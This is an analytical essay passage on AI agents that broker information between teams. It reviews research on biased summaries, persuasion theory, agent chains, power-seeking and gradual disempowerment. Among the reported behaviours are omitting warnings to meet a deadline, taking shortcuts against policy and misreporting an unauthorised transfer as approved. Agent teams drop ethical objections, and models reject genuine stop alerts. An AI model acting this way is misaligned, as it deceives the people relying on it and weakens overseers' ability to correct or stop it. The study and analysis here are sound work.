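The order of information can affect a decision even when nothing is left out. A summary could open with a double charge, or mention it below the engineers' holiday dates, where someone reading on a phone may never see it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an AI shopping agent, looking at pictures of two products at the same price, chose the first one in every trial. This preference weakened as the price difference grew.

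Compression shortens what the agent does include. Priya's post could become "Priya says it should be fine", which keeps her view but drops the condition about paying with two cards.

Framing presents the same facts in different words, as in "nine of ten tests passed" and "one of ten tests failed". In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, a shopping agent built on GPT-4o preferred a product that nine in ten buyers keep to one that one in ten return, and the difference in wording was worth 22.3 percent of the price. Writing 25 percent as "1 in 4" had no effect, so the agent responded to the contrast between gain and loss rather than the number's format.

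Timing can matter as much as content. If the agent learns of the double charge ten minutes after posting Thursday's summary, it can send an update at once or wait until Friday, after the email has gone out.

Choosing who receives the information has a similar effect. The support manager could hold the email back, but a new member of staff who heard the same news might assume the manager already knew.

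Finally, the agent can choose whether to name its source. If it tells the support team that "Priya, who wrote the refund code, is concerned about Friday", they know how seriously to take the warning and whom to call. They know neither if it says only that "there is some concern about Friday".

These choices overlap in practice. Putting a warning in the last line is a choice about order, but it has the same effect as leaving the warning out if the reader stops before the end.

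### What AI summaries leave out and overstate

Models do several of these things without being told to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A summary might turn a result about a certain share of patients into a claim about patients in general, change "worked" to "works", or turn a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. In an office, a model might make the same error by changing "the fix worked on our test accounts" to "the fix works".

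When Peters and Chin-Yee told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, it broadened the findings in 60 percent of its summaries of medical abstracts, compared with 45 percent when they simply asked for a summary. Claude models rarely broadened findings. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may be quite different now. But the newer models in the sample tended to do worse than the older ones, so there is no strong reason to assume that later models have fixed the problem.

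Summaries can also change the tone of a text. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models on news interviews and product reviews. The summaries changed the sentiment of the original in about 22 percent of cases and gave too much weight to its beginning in about 6 percent. In the news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral. In an organisation, the same change might turn an engineer's worry into a routine status update. Some changes went the other way, with 7 to 9 percent of the interview summaries going from neutral to negative and the product review summaries mostly toning down praise.

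Evidence from meetings is closer to the payments case. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) built a system at Microsoft that searches for ordinary questions that meeting assistants answer badly. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2 percent of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1 percent and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3 percent. In more than 60 percent of the failures, the assistant made a speaker sound more confident than they had been, gave a quantity that the transcript didn't support, or credited a remark to the wrong person. Ordinary users would see fewer failures, because the search targeted difficult questions and found about two and a half times as many failures as random questions did.

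Some of these mistakes are easy to fix. *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting software, describes a system that matched voices to names without a list of the people in the workplace. It gave the same employee a different wrong name in each of two meetings. With a list and a recording of the employee's voice, it named the employee correctly in both.

Outright omission may be less of a problem in recent models than inaccuracy. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026), by a team that works on Cisco's meeting software Webex, scored AI summaries of 114 meetings, most of them city council meetings and White House press briefings. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.1 scored 0.89 for completeness and 0.94 for coverage, but the best average accuracy among the three models tested was only 0.58. AI models helped write the reference summaries and did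 the scoring, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for judging how good any of them is.

Human colleagues make such mistakes too, and may make more. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that, in several studies, people preferred AI summaries to human ones, and the AI summaries contained fewer invented details. It also warns that people who give only an overall preference may favour a fluent summary even when it leaves out too much. A fluent summary gives the support team little reason to ask what is missing. Even a perfect 200-word summary of forty threads leaves things out, so an agent can influence a decision without making an error.

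None of these studies tracked what the readers decided. Economists have worked out how far a selective report could sway a perfectly rational reader.

### Persuading a manager who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to carry out and must report the result honestly to a judge. The paper's arithmetic for this example also applies in an office.

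Suppose a manager has to approve or reject 100 projects. She knows that 30 are ready but not which ones, so at first she gives each project a 30% chance of being ready. She thinks approving an unready project is as bad as rejecting a ready one, so she approves a project if she thinks the chance it is ready is at least 50%. A product head wants as many approvals as possible. He can't alter the projects, but he writes the checklist that an agent uses to mark each one "passed" or "failed".

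With no information, the manager rejects everything, because 0.3 is below 0.5. With full disclosure, only the ready projects pass and she approves 30 percent. The product head can do better with a lenient checklist that passes every ready project and also a share $x$ of the unready ones. By Bayes' rule, the manager's belief in a project that has passed is

$$P(\text{ready}\mid\text{passed}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}$$

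She approves if this is at least 0.5, which requires $0.3 + 0.7x$ to be at most 0.6 and therefore $x$ to be at most 3/7. At that value, the 30 ready projects and 30 of the 70 unready ones pass, and the manager approves all 60.

No other checklist can get more than 60 percent of the projects approved. Whatever the checklist, the manager's beliefs must average 0.3 across all the projects. If she approves a share $A$ of them and holds a belief of at least 0.5 each time, then $0.5A$ is at most 0.3, so $A$ is at most 60 percent.

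The agent has said nothing false, since the 60 projects did pass the checklist. The manager knows that half of them aren't ready, but she approves all 60 because each is as likely to be ready as not. She makes the right decision in 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as if she had rejected every project without reading the reports. The reports are therefore of no use to her, but they lead her to approve twice as many projects as she would have with full disclosure.

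The result assumes that the manager and the product head both start from 0.3, and that the manager updates her beliefs correctly, has no other source of information and knows how lenient the checklist is. It also assumes that the product head commits to the checklist, so he can't change a report after seeing how a project turned out. Kamenica and Gentzkow think such commitment is realistic in some organisations. For example, a school can adopt a coarse grading policy, and a firm can decide in advance what information a performance review will collect.

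An agent with fixed instructions meets the commitment assumption better than most people would, because it applies its instructions and has no stake in the next approval. A product head who marked the projects himself would be tempted to pass one more. But the instruction "flag serious problems" is imprecise, so the number of unready projects that get through depends on how the model interprets "serious". The next version may interpret it differently.

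The assumption that the manager knows the rule is even weaker. Few people who read an agent's summaries have seen its instructions, and even those who have could not work out its error rate from them. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), which applies the theory to conversations between language models, also treats a rule known in advance as unrealistic in open-ended dialogue. It has the persuader explain the rule during the conversation instead. A workplace agent could similarly end each summary with a note that the summary mentions only problems serious enough to stop a release.

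If the manager doesn't know the rule, the agent's influence could be larger or smaller than in the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender facing a rational receiver can't gain more in any other communication game than in their model, so 60 percent is the upper limit when the manager interprets reports correctly. But a manager who believes that "passed" means "ready" would approve everything that passed, so the product head could pass all 100 projects. A manager who suspected this would ignore the reports and approve none.

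The calculation in the example does not require a product head with an aim. If 30 unready projects passed only because the agent tends to drop tentative remarks, a manager who knew this would still approve 60. The result does depend on how close she is to changing her mind. If 60 of the projects had been ready, she would have approved all 100 without a report, and the lenient checklist would have gained the product head nothing.

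### An assistant between two workers

The manager in this example only listens, but the people on either side of a broker usually have information of their own. What the broker tells them can affect what they are willing to tell each other. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models this with two workers, a firm and an AI assistant.

The workers could be two regional managers who are adjusting their plans. Each knows whether local conditions call for more activity or less. Each also privately wants a stronger or weaker response than the firm does. The assistant knows the company-wide forecast, which determines how large the adjustment should be. The firm decides in advance how much of the forecast the assistant will disclose. The managers see what it discloses, send each other reports through the assistant, which forwards them unchanged, and then choose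 their own plans. Each manager wants to keep her own loss, $L$, small:

$$L = \gamma\,(p - q)^2 + (1-\gamma)\,(p - w)^2$$

Here $p$ is her plan, $q$ is the other manager's plan, and $w$ is her ideal plan. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is how much it matters that the two plans match. The firm's loss is similar, but with its own targets in place of the managers'.

As long as both managers agree with the firm on the direction of the change, they can be honest about local conditions. Whether they are honest about how strong a response they want depends on the forecast. A manager who wants a moderate response might claim to want a stronger one, so that her colleague moves further in her direction. This would push the colleague much too far when the forecast is low, but it benefits her when the forecast is high, because the moderate and strong plans are then proportionally closer together. Sinchaisri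 and Wang calculate the forecast above which managers stop being honest about their wishes.

The firm may therefore gain by keeping the forecast vague. In one illustration, γ is 0.2, the forecast lies between 1.01 and 1.35, and the managers stop being honest if they learn that it is above 1.2. The firm does best by disclosing the exact forecast if it is very low or very high. If it is between about 1.10 and 1.30, the assistant truthfully reveals only that it is in this range. The average of the range is 1.2, so the managers stay honest.

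If γ is above about 0.41, the firm no longer wants to hear about the managers' wishes, because managers who care a lot about matching each other will each adjust to what the other wants. This moves both plans away from the firm's targets. The firm instead prefers to disclose the exact forecast and have the managers report only local facts.

The firm's preferred policy can leave the managers worse off than if they had talked to each other directly without any forecast, when γ is low and the average forecast is low enough that they would have been honest in that conversation. The assistant helps everyone by informing them better about the forecast. But whenever it reveals a very high forecast, the managers stop being honest about their wishes. The firm loses little from this because it doesn't share those wishes, while the managers lose the benefit of accommodating each other. By the formulas,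 the managers lose about five times as much as the firm when γ is 0.2.

In the illustration, very high forecasts occur about 14 percent of the time. According to the formulas, the firm's expected loss is about 0.2 percent lower than with direct conversation, and each manager's is about 0.9 percent higher. These effects are small, but the assistant produces them while forwarding every report word for word. If the managers could refuse to use the assistant, the firm might have to persuade them by making the forecast vague over a wider range.

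Whether managers report honestly can also depend on when they hear the forecast. Suppose the forecast could be anywhere from 0 to 2 and the assistant reveals only whether it is in the lower or upper half. A manager who hears "lower half" may want to move in the opposite direction from the firm, which would give her a reason to misreport even her local conditions. In Sinchaisri and Wang's example, she reports honestly if she has to report before hearing the forecast, because she must also allow for it being in the upper half, where a false report would hurt her more.

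The model gives little support to the idea that a clever intermediary gains much from controlling delivery. When the managers agreed with the firm on direction and γ was 0.3, disclosing the whole forecast cut the firm's loss by about 3.3 percent compared with direct conversation. Choosing the best disclosure policy cut it by another 0.07 percent, and letting the assistant decide what to forward cut it by about 0.02 percent more. Nearly all the benefit came from the forecast, which the firm could have emailed to both managers. When the managers might want opposite directions and γ was 0.9, these last two gains reached 4.9 and 2.0 percent.

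*Who Should Know What?* (2026) also found that the best amount of information to disclose depends on who receives it. The experiment compared direct negotiation between AI traders with trades proposed by a mediator, using the same 30 simulated markets. For all four models tested, traders who negotiated directly reached better overall outcomes with rough information about how much each trader valued the goods than with exact figures. The mediator did better with exact figures. The decision-makers in the two arrangements also had different goals and prompts, so the recipient may not explain the whole difference.

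### Passing a judgment down a chain of agents

People increasingly receive information that has already passed through several agents. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) tested what happens to a biased input along the way. They used 32 real campaigns from 2025 to remove politicians in Taiwan from office. Three agents each judged whether the politician should go, on a scale from −1 (strongly oppose) to +1 (strongly support), and passed their score, confidence and reasons to the next agent. All three read the same official evidence, but the first also read ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of removal.

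The comments moved the first agent's judgment by 0.171 towards removal, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, so 54 percent of the effect was lost after two handoffs. More of the effect remained when all three agents could read the comments. The effect also varied between the models, which came from three companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgment moved by 0.28 when it was first in the chain, GPT-4.1's by 0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.07.

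The form of the handoff affected later agents' judgments too. With the full message, their judgments differed by an average of 0.097 from those they would have reached from the evidence alone. The difference fell to 0.021 when the message left out the reasons, and to 0.067 when it gave the reasons but no score. An agent that tells support "release looks safe, 8 out of 10" may therefore have less influence than one that explains why, at least if its reader is another agent. The experiment can't show whether the arguments or their wording had this effect.

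A reviewer would have struggled to notice the comments' influence on the agents' judgments. Only 4.9 percent of the agents' written reasons repeated a claim from the comments, but the judgments behind the rest still moved by 0.147. However, the reasons did become more negative in tone.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied groups in which agents could hear from many others. It reports 4,400 simulations of small social networks, covering 55 policy statements. In each simulation, 18 to 42 agents discussed a statement over ten rounds. One or two agents had instructions to persuade. The others could comment, repost, like or stay silent, and after each round the researchers measured how far each one agreed with the statement.

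When two rival persuaders were posting, agents tended to move towards the one whose posts they had just seen. Over a whole simulation, the estimated effect of each persuader's posts added up to between a sixth and a third of the scale. Posts passed on by another agent usually had a much smaller effect, but with all four models there was a measurable effect from the passed-on posts of the persuader who opposed the statement. The agents that passed these posts on had no instructions to persuade anyone, and neither does the payments agent, so this is some evidence that an agent can transmit influence just by passing on information.

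A second persuader limited the first one's influence. With one persuader, agents generally moved away from the opinion their model gave when asked without context. With two, they ended much closer to that opinion, though many wavered on the way. A lone persuader also had less influence in a network where most agents had direct ties to each other. There, 22 to 52 percent of agents moved towards its opinion, compared with 69 to 83 percent in the sparser networks. Only one densely connected network was tested, so something else about it could explain the difference.

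These results are correlations, and the experiment's design tied each agent's starting opinion to its position in the network. With a single persuader, the number of posts an agent saw did not reliably predict how its opinion changed in the next round. The text of the messages again revealed little, since agents announced a reversal of opinion in only 0.18 percent of them.

### When receivers can see the originals

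The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from the same chains in which influence faded. Every agent had all the official evidence about the politician. In 366 of the 576 handoffs, the judgment an agent received differed from the one it had reached from that evidence alone. The agent changed the received judgment in 42 percent of these cases. On average it moved about a quarter of the way back to its own judgment, and it made larger corrections when the disagreement was larger. Receivers who can see the evidence therefore discount what an intermediary tells them, though Hsu and colleagues' agents kept most of it at each step.

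Agents adopted the incoming judgment more often when the sender was the same model (76 percent of these cases) than when it was a different one (53 percent). A company that asks a second instance of the same model to check the payments agent's summaries may therefore get a weaker check than it expects.

Hsu and colleagues did not test receivers who lacked the official evidence. An intermediary seems likely to have more influence over such receivers, because they have no judgment of their own to return to, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. Support is in this position whenever it can't read the engineers' threads.

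Suppose the manager with 100 projects phones an engineer about each of the 60 that passed the checklist, and the calls expose half of the 30 unready ones. She then rejects 15, approves 45, and makes the right decision in 85 cases instead of 70. An agent with fixed instructions would not change the checklist in response, but a product head who found out about the calls could loosen it until 60 of the 70 unready projects passed. The calls would catch 30 of them, and the manager would again approve 60 projects, half of them unready. Her calls would need to expose more than four in seven of the unready projects to keep approvals below 60 however lenient the checklist became.

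People may also not read the evidence, even when they have access to it. Hsu and colleagues put all the official evidence in front of each agent every time, but a support worker might have a link under each line of the summary and no time to open any of them. Links also work better when the summary drops a detail from a statement than when it drops the whole statement. Someone who clicks on "Priya says it should be fine" will find the condition about two cards. But if the summary leaves out the double charge, there is no line about it and so no link to click. Support would have to read the engineers' threads to find it, which is the job they gave to the agent.

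## Whose ends the influence would serve, and when it could be catastrophic

On Thursday morning, the support team reads a cheerful summary that leaves out Priya's doubts about Friday's release. The agent might have left them out for one of three reasons. It might drop tentative remarks from all its summaries, a bias nobody intended. It might be serving someone else, such as a head of payments who told it to keep release news positive, a supplier that trained it to sound upbeat, or an outsider who planted an instruction in a thread it reads. Or it might be pursuing an aim of its own.

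An agent's own aim could be modest. Suppose a manager tells the agent to get the release out by Friday, and it hides the double charge because the support team might object. The manager chose the goal, but no person chose or would have approved hiding the charge. That can reasonably count as the agent's own aim, because its instructions would not reveal it.

### Telling the cases apart

One summary isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but a long series might help. If the agent drops all tentative remarks, it will also leave out hopeful ones, such as an engineer's guess that the release might speed up refunds. If it is serving the head of payments, most of what it leaves out should be bad news. This comparison is only suggestive, because a model can lean towards good news without anyone intending it.

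A better test is to change one thing and rerun the agent on the same threads. If Priya's doubts reappear when a reviewer deletes the instruction about positive news, or a suspicious message in a thread, that text was the cause. A supplier's influence is harder to isolate. Switching to another supplier's model might remove an accidental bias as well as a deliberate one, so the company would probably need the original supplier's training records to tell which it was.

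A reviewer could test whether the agent has an aim of its own by varying whether the omission helps it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used this method with ten models doing simulated office work at a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking money from another team's budget. In two versions of each task the models had permission to use the shortcut, but it helped them finish in only one. They used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help, so they probably took it partly because it was useful. A company could similarly compare a payments agent that has to get the release out by Friday with one that has no deadline.

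An agent's confusion can also look like an attempt to gain power. In the SysAdmin test, Azarm and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished a task and started the next one in the queue without being told to. An AI judge flagged some of the model's behaviour as power-seeking, but the researchers concluded that the model had mistaken the list of tasks for permission to start them, and had guessed what they involved from their names.

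### Does power move to the people who configure agents?

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that agents shift informal power to whoever designs and configures them. Shariff draws on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the right to give an order and the probability that people will obey it. In human organisations the two often diverge, whether or not anyone wants them to. Shariff holds that an AI agent has no interest in building authority for itself, which makes it "a perfect instrument" for the people who control its objective, the actions open to it, and the records it consults to find out what it may do.

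These people may be hard to identify. Engineers, purchasing staff and the supplier each make some of the decisions, often without any record of who had the right to make them. Shariff proposes that companies keep such a record for every agent and have someone independent, such as an internal auditor or a board committee, check it. This would limit the power of chief information officers, and Shariff admits a professional interest in that role. The proposed measurements are still untested.

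The framework fits cases where the agent serves someone else. A single one-line instruction about positive news from the head of payments could shape what the support team reads every morning, without the head of payments ever speaking to them. The case-tracking system in the welfare agency that Markus and Pfeffer describe had a similar effect.

An unintended bias is a worse fit, because it changes Support's decisions without giving anyone the power to change them at will. If the model routinely drops tentative remarks, the people who configured it may not know, and the omissions may hurt them as often as they help. But a head of payments who discovers the bias and leaves it alone because it suits the team is using the agent's influence.

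The framework also assumes that agents do what the people who configure them want, and SysAdmin gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers sometimes sent a model a security alert telling it to abandon its task, together with a code from its original instructions that showed the alert was genuine. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs, calling the alert unverified. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of the alerts as attempts to trick it. Neither model seemed to be after influence, and caution about fake orders is useful, but here it led both models to disobey genuine orders to stop.

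### Why many goals would make influence useful

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue whatever helps with almost any goal, an idea known as "instrumental convergence". Influence over what people know seems to help in this way. An agent told to get releases out on time, reduce complaints or cut costs would find the job easier if the support and engineering teams heard about each other mainly through it. With any of these goals, it could have a reason to answer support's questions itself instead of introducing support to an engineer.

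In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this conflates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals with the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent might likewise care more about writing an honest summary than about releasing on time. An agent that did want influence might also want only a little, much as most people want a salary but don't want to rule the world. Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

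The theory is also of little use for predicting which position an agent would choose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly defends instrumental convergence, but proves that it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, a place between payments and support would help an agent that cares about refunds, while one that cares about contracts would do better between sales and legal, so neither place is more powerful in general. According to the same paper, the theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent that summarises chat threads is far from having that chance.

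Thorstad also doubts that training will produce agents with extreme aims, since language models already understand that finding a cure for cancer quickly would not justify giving everyone tumours. But a model can break a rule it has read. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut to get its task done, and in 69 of them it had first opened the relevant policy or another document that set the limit. These were minor offences, so they don't show that a model would knowingly do something catastrophic.

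*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises a different worry, that penalising power-seeking in training could reward models for seeking power discreetly. A model that had learned not to grab permissions might still gain influence by becoming the source of information everyone relies on, which would look like good service. This is a conjecture, and neither SysAdmin nor *Instrumental Choices* tested it.

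### Do agents seek such positions unprompted?

There is little direct evidence about whose ends the influence would serve. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took a shortcut instead of following the official procedure in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1 percent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. When the official procedure could not work, the rate rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In one trial with a blocked procedure, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

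So these models seem to have broken rules mostly to finish their tasks. Some also misreported what they had done, which matters more for a broker. One Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". But the tasks were short, and each involved a single agent with no long-term memory and no live users, so none of the models had a chance to make two teams depend on it.

The agents that METR found using an unsanctioned message board come somewhat closer, but they were not intermediaries between groups of people. Finding an agent in a central position also proves little, because the agents Zhang and Krishnamurthy studied became central without instruction or apparent effort.

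Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, looked at what agents do with a central position once they have it. Groups of 5 to 20 agents learned by trial and error to play two games. In one of these, Cleanup, agents earn points by collecting apples, but the apples stop growing unless someone spends time clearing waste from the water. The researchers placed the agents in a fixed network and gave each a bonus when certain neighbours did well:

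$$r_i^{\text{total}} = r_i + w \sum_{j \in N_i} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is what agent $i$ earns in the game, $N_i$ is the set of neighbours it "cares about", and $w$ is how much it cares.

One network was a star, in which four agents were each tied only to a fifth agent in the middle. When all the agents cared about their direct neighbours, the middle agent spent all its time cleaning and collected the fewest apples. In another version, the agents cared only about neighbours on the shortest path to the agent with the highest betweenness, which in a star is the middle one. The others then did the cleaning, while the middle agent spent almost all its time collecting apples and ended up with the most.

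The agent in the middle therefore served the others in one version and freeloaded on them in the other. The agents could not change the network, so the experiment can't show whether they would have sought the middle position. The network also carried no messages. The experiment does support Shariff's view that designers' choices matter, but the middle agent's gains depended heavily on what the designers had rewarded the other agents for, so an audit of the middle agent's own instructions could miss the cause of those gains.

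### How an AI organisation lost its own warnings

A group of agents can suppress a warning even if none of them has a reason to. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams of agents built on the same model. The tasks were two pieces of software and ten consulting projects based on conduct that US regulators had penalised. In one project, a bank that earns most from poorer customers who keep refinancing their loans wants to increase its lending profits. An AI grader scored each proposal for business value and gave it what the researchers call an ethics score, which measures how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

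With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' consulting proposals scored 0.55 higher than single agents' proposals for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused the work more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference. In one of the software tasks, the teams wrote programs to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. Their programs cost less per patient than those of single agents but missed more cases.

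The agents' messages suggest how this happened. Managers divided up each project, and an agent that only had to forecast revenue did not consider whether the plan was fair to borrowers. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but the other agents ignored them and then stopped writing to them.

Shen and colleagues also generated 90 consulting organisations of 3 to 16 agents, with different structures, roles and contact lists. These differences had little effect, though hub-and-spoke organisations, in which one agent connects the rest, scored slightly lower on both business value and ethics. If a broker in the middle were the main cause of the lost warnings, the effect would probably be larger. However, every organisation had a communication director who wrote the final proposal, so an objection had to get past that one agent to reach the client, whatever the email network looked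 like. Shen and colleagues never tested an organisation without this bottleneck.

The result also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores nearly disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but was unchanged in a task about recommending news. GPT models showed no consistent gap. The results are good evidence that harmful omissions can arise from the way agents divide their work, but they don't show that this usually happens.

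### Gradual disempowerment

A bad consulting proposal harms one client's customers, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many ordinary uses of AI could together cause humanity to lose control of its future, even if no AI system tries to seize power. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
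2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need human work and thought. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing.
3. If AI takes over much of that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
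5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues would consider this an existential catastrophe.

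Much depends on the second step. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to workers as pay, which gives companies a strong reason to make what workers want to buy. Nobody has seen a modern economy without that link, so it is hard to know how much protection it provides, or how much laws and elections could provide without it.

AI brokers would mainly weaken deliberate control. Voters, managers and regulators can correct only the problems they hear about, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to experience culture increasingly through AI intermediaries that select and interpret it for them. Brokers could also weaken the other kind of control. When an organisation needs people to carry its information, each of them can object, delay or tell an outsider. They lose those chances when an agent takes over the job.

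### What would make a broker's influence catastrophic

For the influence to be catastrophic, several further things would probably have to be true at once. One model would have to serve many organisations, including essential ones such as hospitals, banks, power companies and ministries. The agents' errors or aims would have to be correlated, so that they went wrong in the same way at the same time. And the organisations would have to be slow to recover.

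Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that when AI agents shop on people's behalf, the agents' mistakes do not distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Prices may stop reflecting what people want if the mistakes are correlated, for example because the agents all favour one marketplace or a third party manipulates them.

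The same is true of warnings. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use agents to pass safety warnings to their wards, and each agent has a 5 percent chance of dropping a particular warning. If the agents fail independently, about 50 hospitals will miss it, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. If all the agents are copies of one model and treat the warning identically, there is a 95 percent chance that no hospital misses it and a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 50 in both cases, but only identical agents have a realistic chance of leaving every hospital uninformed. Real agents would fall between these cases, because their instructions and the surrounding messages would differ.

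Correlation would also help anyone who wanted to exert influence deliberately. A supplier, or a hacker with access to the supplier's systems, could slant what thousands of organisations hear by altering one widely used model. This seems more plausible than a catastrophe caused by the agents' own aims, since some people certainly want power.

How fast an organisation could recover depends on whether it still has people who can do the agent's work. A hospital that discovers its agent drops warnings can have staff phone each other the next day, provided they know whom to phone. Kulveit and colleagues describe how firms that expect AI to take over a task stop training people for it before AI can do it, which would make recovery harder. If nobody remembers how to run the hospital's communications without the agent, switching it off could do more immediate harm than leaving it on.

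### Competitors, rivals and the distance from an office to a society

Competition between suppliers is a good defence against correlated errors because hospitals will use different models, although models trained on similar data may share some faults. It also limits any one supplier's power, since customers can leave a supplier that they catch slanting summaries. But competition does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues see it as one of the main causes, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

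Managers, assistants and consultants who gain influence by carrying information have good reason to resist an agent that would take over that work. Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, organised resistance and people's ability to change course when they see what is happening.

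Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that the companies replacing workers would also be influencing the governments and cultures through which people would have to act. Jedlička's objection shows that this outcome isn't inevitable, but not that resistance would succeed. Two of the social forces Jedlička lists, people's attachment to AI and the difficulty of abandoning a technology once society has adapted to it, would favour the agents. Brokers also make resistance harder, because people can organise only if they can learn what is wrong and reach each other, as the Google employees who moved to side channels could.

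The weakest step in the argument is from influence in an office to loss of control over a society. The payments agent can affect what support tells customers, but it can't stop the two managers from meeting, and the company can switch it off. Even the Medici needed a bank and armed supporters as well as their position. An AI broker would probably need something comparable, such as control over money, infrastructure or the people who enforce decisions, and ordinary checks on permissions and resources would have a fair chance of detecting it. Brokerage is therefore more likely to contribute to a catastrophe, by keeping people from hearing about a problem while they could still correct it, than to cause one alone.

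## Measuring the position

A company that wants to know whether two of its teams communicate through an agent already holds much of the evidence, because chat programs, document stores and ticket systems record who sent what to whom. An analyst can turn those records into a map of members and the ties between them, count the paths that run through the agent, and repeat the calculation every month. Deciding what to include in the map is harder than the calculation, which takes seconds.

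### Building the map from logs

*Networks*, a textbook chapter from the Coleridge Initiative, starts with deciding who or what the members of a network are and what counts as a tie between them. Both decisions are fairly easy when each message has a named addressee. *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) mapped conversations among ten AI agents in a simulated café by drawing a tie from each sender to the addressee and adding one to its strength for every message. Of 791 chat entries, the map used the 635 that the agents had sent each other. It left out one empty entry and the 155 that involved the researcher, who is therefore missing from the map despite taking part in about a fifth of the conversation.

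Many workplace messages name no addressee. If an agent posts its morning summary in a channel with 40 members, counting a tie to each member would exaggerate its reach, since some members never open the channel. Counting only the people who reply would miss everyone who reads without replying. Records of who opened the message are a reasonable compromise where the software keeps them.

Documents and tickets carry information too. When Priya writes a release plan and someone in support opens it, information passes between their teams without a message. Drawing a tie from the writer to the reader is usually simpler than adding the plan to the map as a separate kind of member. *Part 1 of n*, an introduction to network analysis, warns that most of the field's algorithms assume a single kind of member and stop working with three or more kinds. For tickets, each handover from one person to the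 next can count as a tie.

Tool calls, the requests an agent makes to other programs, are easy to overlook but important. The payments agent learns what the engineers are doing by searching their threads, and it may never write to them. An analyst who counted only messages would find that the agent had ties to the support team but none to the engineers. The map would then show no brokerage, even though everything the agent tells support comes from the engineers.

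A map of who is allowed to write to whom differs from a map of who actually does. In the formal model behind *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a tie means that two agents are allowed to write to each other, even if they choose not to. Data on permissions is easier to collect, but it can't show when two colleagues stop talking, because their permission remains.

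### Choices that change the result

**Member or channel.** An agent that selects and rewords what it passes on should be treated as a member of the communication network, rather than as a channel between other members. If the analyst treats it as a channel and draws a direct tie between any two people it connects, everyone in payments will seem to be in touch with everyone in support, even though the two teams may have almost no direct contact.

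If an analyst merges two teams' separate AI instances because they have the same name, the map will show a broker that does not exist in the company. Merging the instances makes little difference to the scores if they pass messages to each other.

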